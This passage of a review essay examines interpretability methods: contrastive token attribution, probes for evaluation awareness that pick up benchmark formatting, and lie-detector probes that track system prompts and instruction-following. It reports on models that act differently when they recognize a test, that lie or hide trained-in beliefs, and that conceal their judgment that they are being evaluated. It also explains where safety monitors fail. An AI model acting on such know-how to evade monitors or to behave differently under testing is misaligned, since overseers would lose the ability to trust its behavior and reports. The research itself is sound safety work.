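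Holding the model's earlier output fixed also has a drawback, because the prompt often affects later words through it. If "Newton" leads the model to write "physics", and "physics" leads it to write "momentum", a score for the direct effect of "Newton" on "momentum" leaves out the effect that passes through "physics". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, multiply the scores along each such chain and add up the results. If the first link is 0.8 and the second 0.5, the chain contributes 0.4. On tasks that need several steps of reasoning, this improved existing methods by up to 40% on average. But the calculation sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a word made the output less likely.

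### Why this word and not that one

Much of what makes "brilliant" likely would make "decent" likely as well, including the grammar of the sentence and the fact that the student asked for an opinion. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observed that ordinary gradient scores usually give the most credit to the token just before the prediction. They proposed explaining the difference between two possible outputs instead:

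target = logit("brilliant") − logit("decent")

A token that raises both logits equally now scores zero. This applies a matched contrast to a single output word, and it removes incidental tokens without needing a list of them.

Tan and colleagues tried the idea on mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would have corrected the response. They found a clean pair for only about 200 of the 926 failures. They then scored the prompt with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to gradient times input that passes the difference between the two tokens' logits backward through the model. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the 0.6-billion-parameter model was about to write one. The word "commas" in the instruction barely counted against the comma in that model, but counted clearly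 against it in the 4-billion-parameter model.

On three of the benchmarks, the researchers used the token scores to find a plausible reason for most of the failures, but many of the math errors remained unexplained. These explanations depend on people recognizing which word should have mattered, so they could reflect wishful thinking. Masking tokens gives firmer evidence. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from repeating its mistake.

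The method needs a single point where the right and wrong outputs diverge, which flattery spread over three paragraphs doesn't have. The contrast also includes every difference between the two words, so comparing "brilliant" with "OK" would measure formality as well as flattery.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, put the contrast in the prompt and don't use attribution scores. They take pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and write one prompt that presents the sentences in the right roles and another that presents them in the wrong roles. They measure the perplexity of every token, which is high when the model gives the token a low probability. They then measure how much of the change in perplexity between the two prompts occurs at the words that differ, here "herself" and "himself".

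In a check with nonsense words and one real word, the method correctly attributed most of the change in output to the real word. In tests of four open models on pronoun agreement, verbs that need a living subject, and stereotypes, it attributed at most half of the change to the differing words and some of the rest to the period at the end of the sentence. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones.

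That conclusion goes too far. The two prompts contain the same sentences in swapped roles, and those sentences differ only in the chosen words, so swapping those words must cause the entire change. A period, for example, may become harder to predict because "himself" came before it. The measure shows which tokens are harder to predict, but not what made them so. Punctuation is still worth keeping, since the important word's effect can show up there.

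### Planting a known cause

None of these tests compares the scores with a known right answer. Bastings and colleagues created a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data of text classifiers. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of film reviews and online comments and set the labels according to the tokens. In the simplest version, "#0" meant a negative label and "#1" a positive one. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and the label depended on their order.

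Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcut. Those trained on the altered data scored close to 100% on new examples with planted tokens, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. For the harder shortcuts, the team also put single planted tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that an odd-looking token alone would not reveal the label. Because the classifiers relied on the planted tokens, a good scoring method should rank those tokens first.

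Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, and their results depended heavily on settings such as the baseline. One method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on BERT. Even a perfect ranking would not have revealed the order rule, because high scores for two words cannot show that the words matter as a pair. Sun (2026) describes this limitation for token scores generally in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

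ContextCite tests its method on generative models with *prompt injections*, commands hidden in a document to hijack the model's response. The method ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. But this is an easy case, because a successful injection strongly affects the response and usually no other text has a comparable effect.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) designed a harder test in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five models passages that contradicted facts the models had learned, for example by placing the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so a highlight explanation should attribute the answer to the passage. Some prompts added a second passage that was either irrelevant or gave a different false answer.

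Integrated gradients and average attention were poor guides in most of these settings. The best method used attention weights from the heads that matter most for using context, which fits the AT2 result that some heads are more reliable than others. All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer, and all were biased by position. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to credit the later passage, which was nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods favored the earlier one.

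A passage's position in the prompt is incidental context that is easy to overlook. Sun and colleagues controlled for it by repeating the two-passage tests with the order reversed. A researcher explaining a real output can also reverse the passages and average each one's scores over both orders, provided that the model still gives the same answer.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a looser standard. Its test set joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer, and two other language models mark the words needed to answer the question. An attribution method is then penalized for giving credit to words in the story. But the marked words are the ones a reader needs, and the model under study may have used others. If the story affected the answer, as irrelevant text sometimes does, a correct explanation would receive a lower score.

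### Averaging when the tokens do not line up

Before averaging token scores over prompts, a researcher has to decide which tokens count as the same. "Newton" may appear in only one of 36 prompts, and the fifth word of one prompt doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another.

One solution is to group the words by their role in the prompt and average the scores in each group. Nguyen's shares for the template, the question and the system prompt are such averages. Tan and colleagues averaged scores over the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far, and found that the instruction had a stronger effect against the mistake in larger models. Such averages can show that the instruction mattered, but they don't identify which of its words did.

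Adding up scores across prompts doesn't always cancel the effects of incidental content. Those effects cancel only when positive scores offset negative ones, and Nguyen added up absolute values. A token that raises the output in one prompt and lowers it in the next therefore adds to its total both times. Longer segments also get higher totals because they contain more tokens.

Another solution is to group tokens by word type. *TAME* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. The study scored 409,330 tokens from responses on medical subjects and compared each category's share of the highest scores with its share of the text. For Llama, medical terms made up 2.9% of the text but 0.44% of the score in the top percentile. Words that express unwarranted certainty had 2.4 times their expected share. Here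 averaging removed the effect of topic and preserved that of tone, as a researcher would hope.

Rare words could have produced the same pattern, because a token's score correlated at 0.68 with how unexpected it was. *TAME* therefore split the tokens into five groups by predictability and repeated the comparison within each. Words of certainty were still over-represented in all five, though by a factor of only 1.03 in one of them. Masking the top-scoring 40% of tokens reduced the misalignment 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, so the scores identified tokens that contributed to it. The result for tone still depends on the choice of categories, and a cause that spans several of them would be hard to detect.

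AT2 avoids the problem by learning a coefficient for each attention head, since the model has the same heads for every prompt even though the words change. The coefficient for head 4 in layer 19, for example, can draw on all 2,000 training examples. The internal features that a later section averages over pairs of completions also stay the same across prompts.

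## Probes for evaluation awareness that detect benchmark formatting

Unlike a token score, which applies to a single prompt, a probe is meant to detect a property across all prompts using one direction in a model's activations. Safety researchers would like to use probes to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with real users, and it may never mention the test in its output.

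### Training a linear probe

To train such a probe, a researcher runs the model on prompts from tests and prompts from real users, and saves the activation *a* from one layer, often at the last token. The probe gives each prompt a score:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

A positive score means "evaluation". The simplest choice for the direction *w* is the average activation on test prompts minus the average on user prompts. Logistic regression instead adjusts *w* and the offset *b* until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random user prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

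Suppose an activation has only two entries, one for format and one for context. Format is 3 for a prompt laid out like a benchmark question and −3 for a conversational one. Context is 1 for a test and −1 for a real request. If every test in the training data has benchmark layout and every real request is conversational, the averages are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so *w* is (6, 2). With *b* at zero, tests score 20 and real requests score −20, so the probe has perfect accuracy. But a real request laid out like a benchmark question has the activation (3, −1) and scores 16, so the probe misclassifies it as a test. Accuracy on the training data cannot reveal this error because that data contains no such requests.

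### What control tasks test

An early check on probes addressed a different worry, that a powerful probe might memorize its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognize parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

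A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

Control tasks do not detect a confound in the labels. A probe that relies on benchmark layout will look selective because it will fail to predict random labels, which are unrelated to layout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference holds only if the labels in the real task follow the target property alone.

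Researchers can adapt the idea to a specific confound, but only one they already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One of the control probes was therefore trained on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. Shuffling labels within each format would expose the probe in the example above. Every prompt of a given format has the same label, so the shuffle would change nothing, the control probe would match the real one, and selectivity would be zero.

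### The claim that models represent being tested

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they chose for further work was trained on pairs in which the model gives opposite answers to a question such as whether it knows it is being evaluated. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness instead of spurious correlations.

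On four datasets for studying deception, the probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of the role-playing prompts and 37.0% of those about lying. If the model represents these prompts as artificial, its behavior on them may poorly predict its behavior in real use.

Benchmarks differ from conversation in more than length and special characters. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some real users' math questions as tests because the questions looked like benchmark problems.

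### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the confound directly by building prompts for all four combinations of context (test or user prompt) and format (benchmark or conversational). The tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain multiple-choice questions and math word problems. The user prompts in conversational format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to produce the user prompts in benchmark format. The tests in conversational format were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

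The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 ranges and sampled the same number of ShareGPT messages from each, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. She trained logistic regression probes on last-token activations from ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe on only benchmark-format tests and conversational user prompts, as is common, and the other probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as "evaluation" at layer 24; other layers gave similar results.

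| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0% | 100% |
| Conversational user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed prompt format almost perfectly. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. This had almost no effect, and the probe classified about 0% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. The probe was therefore not simply detecting formality or another model's writing style.

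Some of the benchmark-style rewrites of user prompts had accidentally included answers. Removing them raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. The leaked answers had therefore reduced the effect of the format rather than produced it, perhaps because benchmark questions normally come without answers.

Training on all four groups works for the same reason a matched contrast does. In the two-number example, each label covers both formats equally, so the format entries average to zero. The direction becomes (0, 2), and a user prompt in benchmark format scores −2, which correctly places it on the "deployment" side.

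### What the repaired probe may have learned

The result for the standard probe is convincing for this model and this kind of training data, but the evidence that the repaired probe detects evaluation is much weaker. Each of the four groups has a recognizable origin: exam questions, MuTual dialogues, ShareGPT messages, and ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek-V3. Devbunova tested the repaired probe on held-out prompts from the same groups, so it could have succeeded by recognizing where each prompt came from.

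A linear probe can do this because a flat boundary can separate four tight clusters of activations in general position, however they are grouped, once there are at least three dimensions. Llama's activations have thousands. As a control task, a researcher could put exam questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages in one class, and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. That grouping corresponds to neither format nor context, so if a probe learned it just as well, success on the meaningful grouping would be little evidence of evaluation awareness. Testing on evaluation prompts from new sources would be even better.

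Devbunova ran the repaired probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used in safety testing, and it classified none of them as evaluation. She takes this to mean that such probes are not general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the probe did not learn a general concept of being tested.

The conversational tests are also questionable. Without the question that makes it a test, the opening line of a MuTual dialogue is ordinary conversation, and a model has no obvious reason to think it is being evaluated. The standard probe's 0% may therefore be the better result, and the repaired probe's 100% may mean only that it detected MuTual. These lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched length only between the two groups of prompts used to train the standard probe.

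Llama-3.1-8B is also fairly small, and larger models may rely less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. Formatting and artificial details, such as made-up names, accounted for over 90% of the reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. In models near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and recall of known benchmarks rose to about 35%. However, the reasons a model states may not be why it chose its answer.

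### Probes trained on matched pairs

Devbunova's standard probe also differs from the one Nguyen and colleagues selected, which was trained on opposite answers to the same question. Her experiment therefore doesn't directly show that their probe detects format. In their case, the confound more likely comes from the test data.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the probe separated benchmark prompts from user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. But the prompts on which they measured the AUROC differed in topic, style and length. A direction for "AI evaluator" could also respond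 to formal or structured text, because evaluators tend to write that way.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested this more directly by training probes on contrasting prompts and then running them on Devbunova's dataset. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, and the average across layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. A probe that detected only format would score 0.5 if the four groups were equal in size, so the best-layer probes may have detected something more. But the groups were not equal, and choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results inflates the score.

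Another of the same team's probes, trained on ordinary evaluation and deployment prompts, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that reduced Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. The team concludes that the representation does not depend on format. But the rewrites in this comparison only added text before or after the prompt, such as a notice about testing or a request for a particular output format, so the probe could still detect the original prompt and its layout.

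### Evidence from what models say and do

Researchers can also ask models whether a prompt is a test. Nayan and colleagues did this with Devbunova's prompts, and the best of 32 model runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. It correctly identified over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the user prompts in that format. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds indirect questions so that models cannot rely on the word "evaluation", but a model can answer one of them from style alone, because it asks whether the conversation has spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone.

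A model's spontaneous remarks about being tested are better evidence, because nobody has prompted it to think about tests. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the websites or organizations they named looked real or invented. In 17.7% of its responses, one model, QwQ-32B, wrote in its reasoning that the user might be testing it, and 57% of these passages came from the invented versions. Benchmark layout cannot explain that difference, since the requests in each pair were otherwise the same. QwQ-32B also raised the possibility of a test for 22.9% of a sample of HarmBench requests, the kind of prompt that Devbunova's probes never flagged.

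Abdelnabi and Salem then trained a probe on these passages and edited the model's weights along the probe's direction. The share of responses mentioning a test fell to 0.8% or rose to 57.9%, depending on the sign of the edit. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, though it may control mentions of tests more than any underlying judgment about being tested.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

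It is harder to show that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons whose activity changes when a model writes that someone is testing it. Holding these neurons at their usual values almost eliminated such remarks and made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. However, the loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. The neurons also feed directly into refusal, and preserving that part of their output reversed about half of the drop. Steering along an "evaluation awareness" direction may therefore change refusal through something other than awareness.

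### Labels for what the model recognizes

All of the probes tested on benchmark and user prompts are scored against labels that record where a prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test. If a real user sends a multiple-choice question, the model may reasonably conclude from the layout that it is an exam. A probe that then classifies the prompt as "evaluation" is right about the model, but the label counts it as wrong. Probes for lying, covered in the next section, also depend on labels that may not match the model's state.

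Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt according to the model's own judgment. It appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so the model relied heavily on exam-like cues. The sign also depended on more than format, because a system prompt stating that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset shown, including MMLU. Telling the model that it was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%.

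The labels still carry some of the original confound. To train the model to hide its reasoning, the team kept benchmark prompts where the sign appeared and user prompts where it didn't, which may have strengthened the link between the sign and benchmark formatting.

Ten linear probes built on the original model mostly failed to predict the sign. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. Another probe, based on the contrast between a real user and an AI evaluator, reached 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but was no better than chance on the other three datasets. Every BBH prompt in the experiment began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

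## Lie detectors that track the system prompt and instruction-following

A lie detector for a language model is usually a linear probe that scores how honest an answer is, trained like the probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers hope to use such probes to audit models before release and monitor them afterwards. Under a common definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A wrong answer may just be a mistake, so researchers also need evidence of what the model believes. The easiest way to get clear examples is to instruct a model to lie about facts it knows.

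### Instructions that give the label away

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) derived an honesty direction by placing the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful. In a later version, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researcher supplies the start of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. It can't learn from whether the statement is true, because its input excludes the statement's last five tokens.

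In this contrast, the researcher matches the answers but lets the prompts differ. The difference therefore still contains every effect of the instruction to be deceptive, including playing a role and obeying an odd request.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the facts only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But only the instructions differ between the two classes, so they would also explain most of the variance if the probes merely recognized kinds of system prompt.

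Some early results were also too optimistic because of a coding problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed the later version, reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

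### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models that play characters with false beliefs. They wrote short system prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", for 15 *anti-factual personas*. Five come from the real world (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). Each persona answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts.

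Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question in a short sentence, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers kept the questions on which all three models gave a clearly true answer as the assistant and a clearly false one in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

The team defined a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and discarded questions where the answers did not match the facts. An answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the persona. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged is misinformed whatever the model's reason for writing it.

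### Placing both answers after the same prompt

In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe that only recognized persona prompts would score perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues remove this clue with *shared-persona prefill*, in which they insert the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, in separate copies of the conversation, as if the model had written them. The conspiracy theorist affirms the Moon landing in one copy and denies it in the other, and everything before the answer is identical.

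In the table below, the "did you lie?" probe, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked that question after its answer. The DolusChat probe uses a dataset from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) that pairs a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same system prompt and question. The deceptive reply contradicts information in the system prompt.

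The scores are AUROCs for Llama, averaged over the 15 personas. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate the false answer as more honest. The team added the second row, a chat-format version of the first probe.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
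| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat pairs | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The probes that lost little were trained on data in which the prompt did not reveal the label, but such data does not guarantee a small loss. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on statements in chat format fell from 0.672 to 0.215. The DolusChat probe held up on all three models, and its scores on the two Gemma models rose slightly.

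A probe that tracked only the system prompt would fall to 0.5 under this control, because the prompt no longer differs. The "did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328, so it must also respond to something in the answers that makes it score the false one as more honest. After a flat-earther prompt, the false answer is more probable than the true one, agrees with the persona's belief and follows the prompt, and any of these could explain the result.

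### Setting truth against a suspected confound

Von Klinski and colleagues built a test set for each suspected confound, in which false answers always have the confound and true answers never do.

The likelihood set uses a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the user asks whether 11 is prime. In all 100 pairs, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

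In the test of persona belief, the system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the model to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora's belief but breaks no instruction.

Each prompt in the compliance test contains a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

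Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests on Llama. On the compliance test, eight of the nine versions scored between 0.032 and 0.393, meaning they usually gave "[11]" a higher honesty score than "(13)". The ninth, based on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on persona belief. The versions did better on the likelihood test, where three scored above 0.98 and only one scored below chance.

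A probe can respond to truth and still have a very low compliance score. Suppose a probe adds 1 point for a true answer and 3 for a compliant one, and subtracts the same amounts otherwise. The true but noncompliant "(13)" scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the false but compliant "[11]" scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the false answer always scores higher. A probe that ignored truth would produce the same ranking. Testing the other two combinations, "[13]" and "(11)", would show how much each property contributes, as Devbunova's four groups did for format and context.

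The compliance test also can't explain which probes fail under the shared persona prompt. The DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but the best score of any earlier probe under shared-persona prefill. The model may treat obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character as different things.

### A probe trained on answers that break instructions

To remove these confounds from the training data, von Klinski and colleagues took true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated, and placed them after a request to state a fact. They then added *forced-opposite questions*, in which the model can obey the system prompt only by answering falsely. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The false answer to these questions was also the more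 likely one, receiving over 99% of the probability that the models assigned to the two answers.

A third of the training examples have this form. In the other two thirds, true statements comply with the request for a fact, so compliance and truth are still correlated overall. With the same invented numbers as before, the average true example has a truth value of 1 and a compliance value of (2/3) × 3 − (1/3) × 3 = 1. The average false example has −1 for both. A probe built by subtracting one average from the other would therefore weight truth and compliance equally and still score "[11]" above "(13)". The team used logistic regression, which gives more weight to truth here because classifying by compliance gets a third of the examples wrong, while classifying by truth gets them all right.

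The new probe scored 0.980 on Llama with the original prompts, 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on all three confound tests. The confound tests only check that the repair worked, since the team designed the training data to break the same correlations. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. The new probe's overall persona scores were at least 0.900 on all three models, although the DolusChat probe scored higher on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt, by 0.934 to 0.900. Fictional personas were the hardest, and for the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt.

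Part of its advantage comes from which token it reads. The original probe trained on statements reads each statement's last token. Reading the end-of-turn token instead raised its score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898 on Llama, but its compliance score was still only 0.164. Adding the forced-opposite questions to the chat-format version raised compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.976 (0.975 without the chemical symbols).

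### Whether a character's false claim is a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that in much of the field's data the model is playing a role. A model playing a role may not be trying to deceive anyone, like an actor who plays a liar. They add that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In more obviously fictional scenarios, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

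Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such changes using 15 historical characters, including Darwin, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They measured belief with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the score of a character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user replied that many experts disagree, the model stood by these beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.124, and the model then stood by the false beliefs 62% of the time.

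The replies to the challenge are more useful evidence than the truth probe, which may have its own confounds. They suggest that a model with a light persona keeps most of its factual beliefs, which supports the default-belief definition for the short prompts that von Klinski and colleagues used. The definition is harder to defend for a model that has had deeper character training.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, label one of their datasets the opposite way. They ask the model to pretend to be dishonest and count true statements as the lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The same probe would score about 0.72 if the labels were reversed to match the default-belief definition, so a low score can come from a disagreement over what counts as a lie.

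This dispute doesn't affect the compliance test, because the test contains no character. Under any of these definitions, "(13)" is no less honest than "[11]", so a lie detector should not rate it as less honest.

### Answers the model did not choose

Prefilled answers raise a separate problem. Under the shared persona prompt, the researchers inserted a truthful sentence that the model was unlikely to generate itself. A probe might fail because such text is unusual.

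Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which favors the true answer. The average over all ten probes, including their own, was 0.798, compared with 0.676 under the persona prompt and 0.778 with the original prompts. The "did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The failures therefore depend on whether the surrounding prompt favors the true answer or the false one, and prefilling alone doesn't cause them. But the probe based on honest and untruthful instructions fell to 0.602 after the assistant prompt, so prefilling may have affected it.

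Lie detectors can also be tested on models that have learned to lie, without prefilled answers or a telltale system prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. One model used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The team kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For the probe based on honest and dishonest instructions, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. For the "did you lie?" probe, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

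The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 when a system prompt told the original model to hide the user's gender in the same way. It therefore seems to do worse when the behavior is trained into the weights instead of prompted, which would make sense if the probe relied partly on the prompt. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents lying. The instruction-based probe was already near chance on the prompted version, so the lack of a system prompt can't be the main reason it failed.

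### Confounds that nobody has named

On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confounds. One possible confound is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. For example, a model playing a flat-earther might well admit to lying after saying the Earth is round.

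In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found another gap in a probe that had been repaired in a very similar way. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using plain questions, and its ratings flipped when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. They then retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, which are much like the forced-opposite questions, and replayed long conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The new probe still rated general science facts correctly, but its ratings flipped on questions about the topic of the conversation. The consciousness conversation had a similar effect when Gemma wrote its own side of it. The persona tests use single questions, so they can't show whether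 the probe of von Klinski and colleagues would stay accurate in a conversation like this.

Unlike these tests, the image experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, described in the first section, doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular confound beforehand. Its second probes learned directions, called *false-positive concept vectors*, from the first probes' mistakes. For cars, both probes responded to roads and vegetation. When the team subtracted the second direction from the first, these features became much less prominent. On average, a concept's two directions were also more alike than the directions for some pairs of related concepts, such as sink and toilet.

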